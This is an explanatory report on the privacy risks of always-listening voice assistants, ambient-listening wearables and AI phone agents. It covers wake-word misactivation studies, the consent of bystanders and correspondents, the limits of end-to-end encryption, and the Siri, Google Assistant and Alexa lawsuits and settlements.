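# Privacy risks of always-listening voice assistants and AI phone agents: consent and confidentiality

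## What these assistants collect, and whose consent is at stake

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant carry out spoken commands, such as setting a timer or placing a call. They run on phones, watches, cars and smart speakers. By 2021 the world had more than 3 billion smartphones, all with an assistant and most with it on by default, according to the *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's privacy regulators agree on common guidance. Newer products include wearables that process nearby speech all day and summarize it, and AI phone agents that read messages and screens to run errands for the phone's owner. All of these can take in other people's words along with the owner's, but at different points.

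### The path of a spoken request

The microphone is on before anyone gives a command. The device holds the last few seconds of sound in a buffer, temporary memory that it continuously overwrites, while it listens for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) states that Echo speakers write no audio to permanent storage, and that they send nothing to the cloud until they detect the wake word or somebody presses the button. These devices are "always listening" in the narrow sense that they process sound all the time, though their makers say they discard nearly all of it.

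The software that detects the wake word gives each stretch of sound a confidence score, the EDPB explains, and the device wakes when the score passes a threshold. If the developer sets the threshold too low, the device wakes for the wrong words; if too high, it misses the wake word. Apple's engineers have described how this worked in iOS 17, the 2023 iPhone software. A small neural network on a low-power chip sorted each slice of sound into 23 categories, with three for each of the seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, one for silence and one for background noise. A second program combined the results from successive slices into a score for the whole phrase. If the score was high enough, a larger model on the main processor checked again, and on a personal device the software also compared the voice with samples the owner had recorded during setup. Even so, the engineers list "seriously"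 and "cereal" among the words that can set off Siri. When a device starts to record or respond although nobody said the wake word or pressed the button, the event is called a misactivation.

Apple runs the second check for the wake word on the device, while an Alexa speaker starts streaming audio to Amazon before the second check. Amazon's servers then look for the wake word again and end the stream if they do not find it, according to Amazon's undated *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. By then, the first moments of a conversation have left the house. The EDPB points out that a second check on the server gives developers an incentive to set a low threshold on the device, so that the assistant almost never misses its owner's wake word, and to leave the server to reject false alarms. The server does not reject all of them. Amazon tells customers that they can find and delete recordings from "false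 wakes" in their history, and laboratories have measured how often misactivations occur.

The recording also begins before the wake word. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, a page for developers, specifies 500 milliseconds of earlier audio, which helps the system adjust to background noise. Google's undated page on Google Assistant, the predecessor of its Gemini assistant, allows for "a few seconds before the activation" to capture the entire request. A few seconds can hold a whole sentence that the speaker meant for someone else in the room, while half a second holds only a word or two. The recording stops when the software determines that the exchange is over, but the microphone may stay open for further requests. Amazon's undated *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes a Follow Up Mode that accepts these requests without the wake word. Joining Alexa+, the newest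 version of Alexa, turns this mode on for compatible devices.

Next, speech recognition turns the audio into text, and another program works out what the speaker wants and extracts the details needed to do it. If an outside company's app handles the request, the assistant's maker passes on those details, which the EDPB warns can include health information. Some devices do the speech recognition themselves. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, directs owners to a setting that shows whether their device does. If it doesn't, the audio goes to Apple's servers.

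The companies may keep the text of a request even when they do not keep the audio. As of February 2026, Apple stored no Siri audio unless the owner opted in, but it could keep transcripts for up to two years, under a random identifier not linked to the owner's account, and review some of them. Google does not save Assistant audio by default either, but human reviewers, some from outside companies, read the text of queries after Google has detached them from the account. If an Alexa owner chooses to save no recordings, Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Amazon's reviewers see what the company calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, permits Apple to store the audio of owners who opt in and its employees to listen to it.

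A promise not to keep audio protects less privacy than it seems to, since a transcript of a private remark reveals most of what the recording would. All of this comes from the companies' own accounts of their systems, which are decent evidence of how the systems are designed but little evidence of how often they fail.

### Two designs that need more

Ambient listening is the continuous processing of nearby speech, without a wake word or command, in order to transcribe or summarise it. A product that offers to remind its owner what somebody said at lunch has to process all the speech it can make out and select afterwards, because nobody knows at the time which remarks will matter later. In Siri Recap, an Apple Watch feature that was still in beta in early December 2026, the owner's iPhone transcribes and condenses the speech, and Apple's servers turn the condensed text into a summary. Apple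 keeps no audio, but a summary can contain any name that somebody said aloud. The software gives priority to conversations that the owner is part of, using signals such as how long and how intelligibly people speak, so it can also prioritise someone speaking clearly at the next table.

A phone agent is AI software that reads data on a personal device and carries out tasks in its apps for the owner. These tasks depend on information scattered across apps. If an owner asks her agent to tell Sam she is running late and to move their booking, the agent has to work out which Sam she means, read her messages with Sam to identify the booking, open the restaurant's app and perhaps use a stored card. Older assistants already did a little of this. Siri, for example, may send Apple the owner's contact names and relationships so that it can tell who "my dad" is. Amazon now lists calendars, emails and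 linked accounts among the data Alexa uses. Agents get this data in several ways, including reading notifications and operating the screen through accessibility settings.

In The Star's *AI agents 'perilous' for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says* (2026), Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argues that an effective agent would need access to the apps that hold card details and contacts. Whatever it gathers then sits in its context window, the text an AI model works from during a task, where the data is at greater risk. Signal has an obvious stake in this, and an agent with a narrow job could work with much less access. But her general point holds for any agent that answers messages, since it has to read them first.

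### Owners, bystanders and correspondents

Owners set up the device and accept its terms, at least formally. They can change the settings, watch for the indicator light and delete their history, while nobody else can do all three.

A bystander is a person whose speech or image someone else's device captures. Visitors, the owner's children and shop workers are all bystanders. *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes a barista who did not know that a customer's watch was summarising their chat. A smart speaker at least lights up when it records, so a visitor who knows what the light means can object. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Siri Recap gives people nearby no cue.

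A correspondent is a person whose messages are stored on someone else's device, where an agent can read them. Correspondents may never have been in the same room or country as the device, and may have written the messages years before the agent existed. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines sort the people whose data an assistant processes into registered users, unregistered users who knowingly speak to it, and accidental users who activate it unknowingly. A correspondent fits none of these categories, which date from when assistants mostly answered spoken questions.

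None of these people has consented merely by not objecting. The usual tests, in ethics and in European data protection law, are that consent is informed, specific, freely given and revocable. Informed consent requires knowing who is collecting what, and why. Specific consent covers only the use a person agreed to. In the EDPB's reading of EU law, a company may process speech to carry out a user's request, but needs separate consent to build a profile from it. Consent is freely given only if refusing is a real option. For example, an assistant that recognises people by their voiceprint must offer equivalent functions to those who decline, according to a law firm's note on the EDPB's draft, which Mondaq published in 2021.

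Owners' consent only partly meets these tests. Someone who joins Alexa+ for its better answers also gets Follow Up Mode, even if she never thought about the microphone. She can delete her recordings later, but Amazon reserves the right to keep using systems it has already trained on them.

Bystanders usually haven't consented, since a person who doesn't know about the device can't agree to it. European law defines consent as an "unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, and the European Data Protection Board thinks it highly unlikely that setting off a device by accident could count as one.

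Correspondents are the hardest case because they did agree to the recipient reading their messages. It's a stretch to treat that as agreement that a company's software may read them too, and the owner can't give that permission for them. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, recommend that AI features in encrypted messaging stay off until users opt in, and they list group consent among the things that complicate meaningful opt-in. In a group chat of ten people, one member's settings can expose what the other nine wrote.

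### Confidentiality and the norms of a setting

Information is confidential when it stays within the relationship in which somebody shared it. Confidentiality is separate from the consent of the phone's owner, who can break a friend's confidence by agreeing to all of the phone's terms.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a more general way to judge such cases in her 2004 article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity". She argued that people object when information moves in a way that breaks the norms of the setting it came from, not to the movement itself. Describing a flow of information means specifying the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

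In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman gives the example of his gym, where signs forbid live streaming. Members may film their own routines for themselves or a coach if they keep other people out of the shot. The camera and the room are the same in both cases, but the gym objects to the wider audience and the strangers in the background.

Nissenbaum's theory suits bystanders and correspondents better than consent does, because it gives them grounds for complaint even if no one ever asked for their consent. Its weakness is that norms change. Cox reports that some people around San Francisco now assume that someone is recording them. If everyone came to expect this, a test based only on expectations would protect little. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether the new practice serves the purposes of the setting. Recording therapy sessions could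 fail this test even if clients expect it, because therapy works badly when clients hold back.

### Where end-to-end encryption stops

End-to-end encryption prevents the service that carries a message from reading it. The sender's phone scrambles the text, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it with a secret key that the service never holds. According to Knodel and colleagues, an outsider should be unable to learn even which letter a message begins with while it is encrypted. People often assume that this protection settles the privacy question for messages.

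But the recipient's phone has to turn the message back into ordinary text so the recipient can read it. After that, the encryption doesn't control who else sees it. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a letter in code, which the friend who decodes it can show to anyone, however carefully the writer encoded and delivered it. They add that the comparison breaks down because the friend has to decide to show the letter, whereas a company can set up phones to pass on readable copies without the user doing anything.

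Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the images, including any open chats, in a searchable database. jlund (2025) explains in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that Signal responded by marking its window with the same flag that stops people from taking screenshots of films. The setting protects only the computer it runs on, so a Signal user who keeps it on has no control over the copy of her messages on a friend's computer.

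Encryption still keeps the messaging company, and anyone who breaks into its servers, from reading messages that an AI agent can access. Whittaker's statement that an agent's access to Signal messages "really nullifies our reason for being" therefore goes too far as a general claim. She said this to an audience in Helsinki, according to Fortune (2025), and The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* relays the same argument from June 2026. Knodel and colleagues think AI processing can be compatible with encryption if the work stays on the user's device, or if no third party can see the content and the system uses it only for that user's request. An agent that doesn't meet those conditions adds a reader at one end of the conversation who sees both sides of it.

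| Design | What it captures | When | Where processing happens | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word assistant | The request, plus up to a few seconds of earlier sound | After the wake word, a button press or a misactivation | Wake-word check on the device; the rest there or on company servers | Owner, and bystanders within earshot |
| Ambient listening | Any nearby speech the microphone can make out | Continuously, while the feature is on | Varies; for Siri Recap (2026), watch and phone, then Apple's cloud | Owner and bystanders |
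| Phone agent | Messages, notifications, contacts, screen contents | During a task, or continuously if the agent monitors alerts | On the device, in the cloud, or both | Owner and correspondents |

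## Laboratory measurements of voice assistants

How often a voice assistant records by mistake depends first on the minimum score its software requires to accept a sound as the wake word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, found this score for a first-generation Amazon Echo by taking control of its software, which let them read its settings and decrypt its traffic with Amazon.

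The model that detected the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, since the Echo's small processor had to run it all day. The model scored each match between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.57, the speaker lit up and began to stream audio. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the speaker sent no audio. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or in a call, presumably because other sound makes a real wake word harder to pick out.

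When the second check on Amazon's servers rejected the sound, the episode lasted only a second or two, but the speaker had already uploaded at least that much audio. If the servers also wrongly accepted the sound, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

### The trade-off between two errors

A higher threshold reduces misactivations (false accepts) but increases missed wake words (false rejects). Reducing both requires a model that better separates wake words from other sounds. False accepts have far more chances to occur, because an owner might address her speaker ten times a day while the software scores every other word within range. Even a tiny false-accept rate therefore produces regular misactivations.

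In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), who work at Samsung, measured this trade-off for a check that comes after the wake-word detector. They used 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant, each labelled by human annotators as intended or accidental. A language model used the transcript, sound and context to judge whether each activation was accidental, and the system blocked it if the model's confidence that it was accidental reached a set threshold. Unlike on the Echo, a higher threshold makes this check more lenient.

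| Confidence needed to block | Accidental activations let through | Genuine requests blocked (clean audio) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 44.7% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 74.6% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 97.2% | 0% |

At the 0.85 setting, the check performed worse on poor audio, blocking 21% of genuine requests with background noise, unclear pronunciation or similar problems. Ignoring one request in five would soon annoy an owner, who may never notice a brief misactivation, so companies have a commercial reason to prefer a more lenient setting. At the 0.90 setting, letting the software learn from owners' reactions, such as saying "stop" after an unwanted reply, reduced both errors, but the check still let through 59% of accidental activations. Over a third of the activations in this test set were accidental, but this figure can't be used to estimate the share in homes.

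### Playing television to smart speakers

The two best-known measurements of misactivation date from 2020, and both used speakers and software from 2019 and early 2020. They are outdated, but their details still matter because people continue to quote their numbers.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven smart speakers in a soundproofed cabinet. The speakers ran Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri or Microsoft's Cortana. The shows had hundreds of voices, more than a million words and searchable subtitles. A camera filmed the speakers' lights while a router logged their internet traffic, and the team compared both with the recordings that Amazon and Google listed in the owner's account. They discarded any activation that occurred within 20 seconds of the wake word appearing in the subtitles. They ran the test twice in the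 US and twice in the UK. In the US they also replayed the passages that had caused misactivations, ten more times for most of the speakers.

In the US tests, the Cortana speaker misactivated at 54 different points in the 134 hours of television, an Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" at 53 and an Apple HomePod at 51, or about 0.4 per hour each. The 0.95 per hour in the paper's abstract is the rate for the worst single pairing of a speaker with a show, the same Echo Dot with *Riverdale*. In early 2020 CBS News reported 1.5 to 19 activations a day, based on preliminary results that Dubois and colleagues replaced after improving their analysis.

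The median misactivation lasted 4 seconds or less on every smart speaker, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough for someone to mention a diagnosis and who has it. Some triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "I'm sorry" for "Hey Siri". Others are harder to explain, and the researchers often could not reproduce a misactivation by reading the same line aloud. *Narcos* caused the most misactivations per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue. The researchers infer that people who do not speak English clearly, or who are further from the device, may be at higher risk of misactivations. If so, a visitor speaking another language across the room is more exposed than the device's owner.

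Most misactivations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the plays, so the same sentence could activate a speaker one time and not the next. Owners therefore can't protect themselves by learning which phrases to avoid.

### Searching for the sounds that trigger a speaker

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor taped over each speaker's indicator. They played 13 samples of 24 hours each, drawn from television shows, newscasts and speech datasets used to train software. They played every sample twice, then replayed a ten-second clip of each suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers then confirmed that nobody in the clip had said the wake word or a closely related word such as "Alexander".

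Over those 312 hours, the researchers counted 198 accidental triggers for Cortana, 100 for "Alexa", 80 for "Computer", 67 for "Amazon", 43 for "Echo", 23 for Google's wake phrases and 9 for "Hey Siri". Six hours of noise without speech or music triggered nothing. About half of the triggers, depending on the wake word, also passed the second check in the cloud, but Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of Cortana's 198.

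The team then tried to predict triggers from pronunciation. They measured how far a word or phrase is from the wake word with a weighted count of differences:

distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

Here S is the number of speech sounds that differ, D the number missing, I the number of extra sounds, and N the total number of sounds. The weights s, d and i express how much each kind of difference matters. To find them, the researchers played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and recorded which words set off a speaker. The best weights were 1.46 for a changed sound, 1.30 for a missing one and 0.24 for an extra one. A phrase with several extra sounds can therefore still trigger a speaker, provided it contains most of the wake word. For example, "my cereal" set off "Hey Siri", and "fresh parmesan" set off "Amazon". When the researchers also adjusted the weights for individual sounds,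 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" triggered the speaker, compared with 17 when they used an unweighted count.

The choice of wake word therefore affects privacy, and Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word phrases. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) similarly describes "Anne" as a poor wake word because it resembles "and", while "Anastasia" resembles few other words. Amazon let owners choose among the four words tested, but the two 2020 studies had conflicting results for "Alexa". It caused the most triggers of the four in the German team's tests, while Dubois and colleagues list the Echo Dots set to "Alexa" among the devices with fewer misactivations.

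The results for Apple differ even more. The HomePod misactivated at 51 points in 134 hours in one study and 9 in 312 hours in the other, so the hourly rate was about 13 times higher in the first. Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap. Schönherr and colleagues used ten replays to confirm each trigger, and most of the misactivations that Dubois and colleagues recorded did not recur reliably. Different software versions, rooms and soundtracks may account for the rest. The number of verified triggers that Schönherr and colleagues reported also fell, from more than 1,000 in the 2020 version of their paper to more than 350 in the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022). Misactivation rates are specific to each experiment, so quoting one as a general property of "Siri" or "Alexa" overstates the evidence.

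### Whether the rates still hold, and what they would add up to

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on speakers sold since 2024, so the current rate of misactivations is unknown. They still happen: Saraswat and colleagues call them "a persistent challenge", and Amazon still tells customers how to delete the recordings. Better detection models may have lowered the rate, but devices that accept follow-up requests without a wake word can go wrong in new ways.

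An old rate can still show how rare errors add up. The Echo Dot set to "Echo" had 53 misactivations in 134 hours, a figure that combines two plays of the same material. The rate for a single play would be 0.40 per hour if every misactivation had occurred in both plays, and would average 0.20 if each had occurred in only one. If a household has one such speaker within range of three hours of television or conversation a day, and this speech sets it off as often as the test material did, it would misactivate between 4.2 and 8.4 times a week.

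At that rate, a million such speakers would misactivate 4.2 to 8.4 million times a week. About a tenth of this speaker's misactivations lasted 8 seconds or more, so 420,000 to 840,000 of them would be long enough to catch a sentence or two. Nearly all would leave a recording with Amazon under the settings of the time, because more than 96% of the activations that the camera detected matched those in the company's logs. Companies have had people review some accidental recordings, which has led to lawsuits and settlements.

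The estimate depends heavily on the starting rate. At the HomePod rate found by Schönherr and colleagues, the same household would have at most about 0.6 misactivations a week, and a million such households would have at most about 600,000. The three hours a day is also an assumption, and television may be a poor substitute for people talking at home. One of the German team's samples was recorded at real dinner parties, where people speak less per hour than actors do. In 24 hours of these recordings, the "Alexa" speaker misactivated once and the "Amazon" speaker ten times.

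Dubois and colleagues ran a few tests outside the cabinet and found no significant difference, but neither team took measurements in occupied homes. Amazon could do this far better than any university. When Schönherr and colleagues requested their own data, they found that Amazon had already marked some recordings as "not intended for Alexa". Counting these recordings per speaker per week would remove most of the uncertainty in this calculation, although it would miss any mistakes that Amazon's software had not detected.

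### Alexa requests and advertising bids

Researchers can detect when a speaker sends audio but can't follow the audio through the company's servers. Playback experiments therefore can't test what owners allege in a US lawsuit, which is that Amazon keeps and uses accidental recordings ("false wakes") even after confirming that nobody meant them for Alexa (*Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

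Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, used advertising prices to study indirectly what happens to Alexa users' data. They reasoned that advertisers pay more to reach people they know something about, so if talking to Alexa raised the price of showing someone an advert, information from those conversations had probably reached the advertising market.

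The researchers set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account, browser profile and internet address. Nine represented people with a particular interest, such as cars, dating, fashion or religion. For each of these, they installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps in the category and had a synthetic voice speak the sample commands. The tenth speaker was a control, with no apps and no commands. They used each account's browser to visit websites where software can read advertisers' bids, six times before the spoken commands and 25 times after.

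Installing the apps made no detectable difference to the bids. After the spoken commands, six of the nine invented people attracted significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid for the pet owner was about five times the control's. The paper also reports bids up to 30 times higher, but that figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average, and that account's bids as a whole were not significantly higher.

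The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account. Amazon had inferred advertising interests for three of the nine. It listed fashion and beauty for the fashion account, as expected, but at one point it also listed pet supplies for the smart-home account. After the researchers released their results, Amazon updated its Alexa pages to state that it uses interactions with Alexa to target adverts. This update is stronger evidence of targeting than the bids, because the control account never spoke to Alexa. The bids alone therefore don't show whether advertisers learned what a person is interested in or simply favoured more active accounts.

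The experiment also provides little evidence about eavesdropping, because every command was deliberate. The researchers point out that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings for advertising at the time. Amazon didn't need them, since knowing that somebody had used an app about essential oils was informative enough.

### The belief that phones listen in order to choose adverts

Many people suspect that their phone secretly records conversations for advertisers, often because they saw an advert for something they had just been talking about. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern University tested Android apps for this behaviour and, according to a summary by Dubois and colleagues, found no evidence that apps were secretly recording and transmitting audio. The test could have missed apps that record only under conditions the researchers did not create, and the apps on people's phones have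 changed a great deal since then. Unlike the anecdotes, though, the study looked for the behaviour directly.

The smart-speaker experiments found no constant recording either. Dubois and colleagues found no clear sign of hidden wake words, and the speakers' lights almost always agreed with the companies' logs. In four cases a speaker lit up but the log had no matching entry, and in three of those the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The researchers considered this too rare to indicate secret recording. Schönherr and colleagues took apart an Echo and confirmed that it sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Traffic from the other brands fitted the same pattern, except that a Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word for a second check without lighting up. That is a privacy failure, though it has no apparent connection with advertising.

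The best evidence for the belief seemed to come from the advertising industry. In 2024, sales slides became public in which the American company Cox Media Group offered a service called "Active Listening". Willison (2026), a blogger who had written about the slides at the time, quotes their claim that smart devices "capture real-time intent data by listening to our conversations". In 2024 he theorized that the marketing team had invented an exciting name for ordinary ad targeting and then got carried away with the metaphor.

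The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a similar view in complaints it announced in May 2026 against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. According to the complaints, the service did not listen to conversations or use any voice data, and the companies bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The three agreed to pay $930,000 in total, including $880,000 from Cox Media Group. The FTC finalized the Cox settlement in August 2026, as reported in The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

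The companies settled these allegations, which concern only one product, so the case can't prove that no app records speech for advertisers. But it does remove the most concrete reason to think that one does. According to the FTC, the people with the strongest incentive to sell overheard conversations had none to sell. An advert that follows a conversation has more ordinary explanations, such as coincidence or a search that one of the speakers made afterwards.

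The companies had also told customers that the people they were listening to had "opted in", meaning that these people had accepted apps' mandatory terms of service. The FTC said that clicking through such terms is not opt-in consent to such an invasive service, and that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting voice data on that basis would itself have broken the law.

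## What contractors, courts and regulators have revealed about voice recordings

In 2019, several people who reviewed recordings for voice assistant makers talked to journalists, and lawsuits followed within weeks. Their accounts and the court files show some of what happens to a recording after it reaches the company.

### The reviewers who spoke out in 2019

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of people around the world, some of them contractors, transcribed and labelled Alexa recordings for Amazon. Some handled up to 1,000 clips per shift. Two reviewers in Romania had heard what they believed was a sexual assault. Amazon replied that it reviewed only a tiny sample and that reviewers could not directly identify the customer. But a screenshot seen by Bloomberg showed the customer's first name, account number and device serial number alongside a recording.

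That July, a contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT a collection of Google Assistant recordings. There were more than 1,000, and 153 of them had started without the wake word, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. VRT's reporters traced some of the speakers through addresses mentioned in the clips and played them the recordings. Google had detached the clips from users' accounts, but a spoken address can still identify the speaker. Google said that reviewers heard about 0.2% of clips and that the contractor had broken the company's security rules.

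The 153 recordings are about 15% of the collection, but that isn't an error rate for Google Assistant. Google may have sent reviewers the clips that were hardest for its software to process, and the contractor chose which clips to pass on.

Two weeks later, *The Guardian* published the account of an anonymous reviewer of Siri recordings, whom Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* describes as an Apple subcontractor. The reviewer had heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple said reviewers heard less than 1% of daily Siri activations, typically only a few seconds of each.

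All three companies confirmed that people listened to recordings, so this claim does not depend on trusting the whistleblowers. The companies disputed how much it mattered, mostly by quoting small percentages. But a small percentage can still be many recordings; for example, 0.2% of a billion clips is 2 million.

Apple suspended the reviews and apologised (Axios, *How to claim part of Apple's $95 million Siri lawsuit settlement*, 2025). It then stopped using contractors for the work and let users delete their recordings (MacRumors, 2025), and later moved some of Siri's processing onto the device. Google paused its reviews and asked users to confirm that they wanted to take part before it resumed. Amazon added a setting to opt out of human review, so Alexa owners who did nothing were still included.

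### Thomas Le Bonniec and the French investigation

Thomas Le Bonniec reviewed Siri recordings in Ireland in 2019 for an Apple subcontractor, Globe Technical Services, and went public under his own name the following year. He listened to thousands of recordings, which he said could reveal intimate moments, confidential information and the speakers' identities, according to a news report quoted in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. He first approached data protection regulators, including those of France and Ireland, but did not get the response he wanted, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Apple faces French investigation over Siri user privacy breach*.

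In February 2025 the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint based on his testimony. The Paris prosecutor's office said on October 6, 2025 that it had referred the investigation to France's Office for Combating Cybercrime, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025). No charge, dismissal or other outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026. A French class action is also under way.

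Apple responded that it "has never used Siri data to create marketing profiles", according to SC Media. This doesn't address Le Bonniec's main complaint, that Apple collected the recordings and had strangers listen to them. He is a good witness to what he heard at work, but his job didn't let him see the whole system. He wants the investigators to find out how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it keeps them.

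### Apple's $95 million settlement

*Lopez v. Apple*, a US class action, followed *The Guardian*'s report in 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri recorded private conversations after being activated by accident and that Apple disclosed them to third parties. They also alleged that advertisers received information from these conversations, according to Michigan Public (2025). Some had seen adverts for Air Jordan shoes or a surgical treatment soon after talking about them.

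At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings. In the settlement agreement, Apple "continues to deny any and all alleged wrongdoing and liability" (Axios, *Apple reaches $95 million settlement in Siri lawsuit. What to know*, 2025). Apple later said it settled to move on from concerns about outside reviewers, which it said it had "already addressed in 2019" (TechRadar, *Apple to pay $95 million after Siri “unintentionally” recorded private convos*).

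The final approval order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), issued by Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers unintended activations between September 17, 2014 and December 31, 2024. Only people in the US who had owned or bought a device with Siri could claim, so a visitor who owned no Apple products was excluded even if a friend's HomePod had recorded them.

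Payments from Apple's $95 million Siri settlement began in January 2026, after an appeal was dropped, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining its opt-in program, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*.

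The settlement drew 2.4 million claims and paid about $8.02 per device, according to iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. After roughly $35 million in fees was taken from the $95 million, the per-device payment implies that about 7.5 million devices were covered. That count depends on how many owners heard about the settlement, remembered an accidental activation during a private conversation and thought a few dollars was worth filing a claim, so it doesn't measure how many devices misactivated.

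### Google's $68 million settlement

The Google Assistant case began on July 25, 2019, about two weeks after VRT's report. The plaintiffs alleged that Google's software recorded people who had neither said "Hey Google" nor pressed a button, and that Google sent recordings to outside contractors without consent. They also alleged that sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm could start a recording (Rijo, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, 2026). As in the Apple case, some users complained that Google had used their conversations for targeted advertising (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026).

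In December 2022 Judge Beth Labson Freeman let buyers of Google's devices sue as a group for breach of contract, but she refused to let the people whose recordings were at issue do the same for their privacy claims (*In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). She refused because the plaintiffs' lawyers had limited the two privacy groups to people who had switched on a particular audio setting, then conceded that none of the named plaintiffs qualified. Her decision had little to do with whether the recording had happened. The lawyers had confused the audio setting with another setting in Google accounts, and when the judge asked Google's lawyer what data Google stored with that other setting on, he could not tell her. If neither side's lawyers understood the settings after three years of litigation, it's hard to believe ordinary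 users gave informed consent by choosing them.

The same ruling helps people who live with someone else's device. Google argued that one plaintiff, Melissa Spurr, had no privacy interest in recordings that Google had shared with a human reviewer. Its reason is blacked out in the public version, but the judge's answer makes it fairly clear. She held that Spurr kept her expectation of privacy even though the speakers in her home saved recordings to her husband's account.

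Google agreed to pay $68 million in January 2026, and Freeman gave final approval on October 13, 2026. The settlement covers the period from May 18, 2016 to the court's preliminary approval. About 1.49 million people filed claims. The lawyers get $22.7 million plus costs. Rijo expects people who bought the speaker to receive roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group, whose conversations were recorded, to receive about $2 to $10. The buyers presumably get more because only their claims had won the right to proceed as a group.

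Google denies wrongdoing, and the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026) bars anyone from treating the deal as an admission of "any fact alleged by Plaintiffs".

### How much a settlement proves

These settlements don't prove that phones eavesdrop, though news coverage sometimes treats them as proof. Large companies often pay to end cases they expect to win, so a settlement supports an allegation only to the extent that a company that did what the plaintiffs allege is more likely to settle than one that didn't.

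The size of Apple's $95 million settlement does not reveal whether the company expected to lose at trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that a loss could have cost Apple up to $1.5 billion. If Apple thought it had a 5% chance of losing that much, its expected loss was $75 million before legal fees and bad publicity, so settling for $95 million would have been reasonable. It would have been equally reasonable if Apple had expected to lose but to owe much less.

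The judges did not decide who was right either. To approve a settlement, they had to decide whether it was fair to the people it covered. Judge White found the $95 million settlement "fair, adequate, and reasonable" without deciding whether Siri had recorded any particular conversation.

The advertising allegation is the weakest, since it rests largely on coincidences and both companies settled before a trial could test it. The allegation that contractors heard accidental recordings is much stronger. Its support comes from reviewers' accounts and the companies' own statements in 2019, and the settlements added almost nothing.

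A government case can carry more weight because investigators can demand documents before they accuse anyone. Amazon had sold Echo speakers for children since 2018. In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, in breach of federal law on children's online privacy. They also alleged that it failed to honour parents' deletion requests, keeping written transcripts after parents asked it to delete the audio. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to a civil penalty of $25 million, a sum also mentioned in *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon*, and accepted limits on using data that customers had asked it to delete. This case too ended without a trial, so the allegations were never tested in court, though a court can enforce the limits.

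### Amazon's own figures

The class action against Amazon, *Garner v. Amazon*, started in 2021 and has gone further than the other two, with both sides having to exchange documents. After Amazon settled with the FTC, the court ordered it to produce what could be millions of documents, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) by the plaintiffs' law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow. In September 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik ordered Amazon to hand back business documents that it had withdrawn by "improperly" claiming they were confidential legal advice, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

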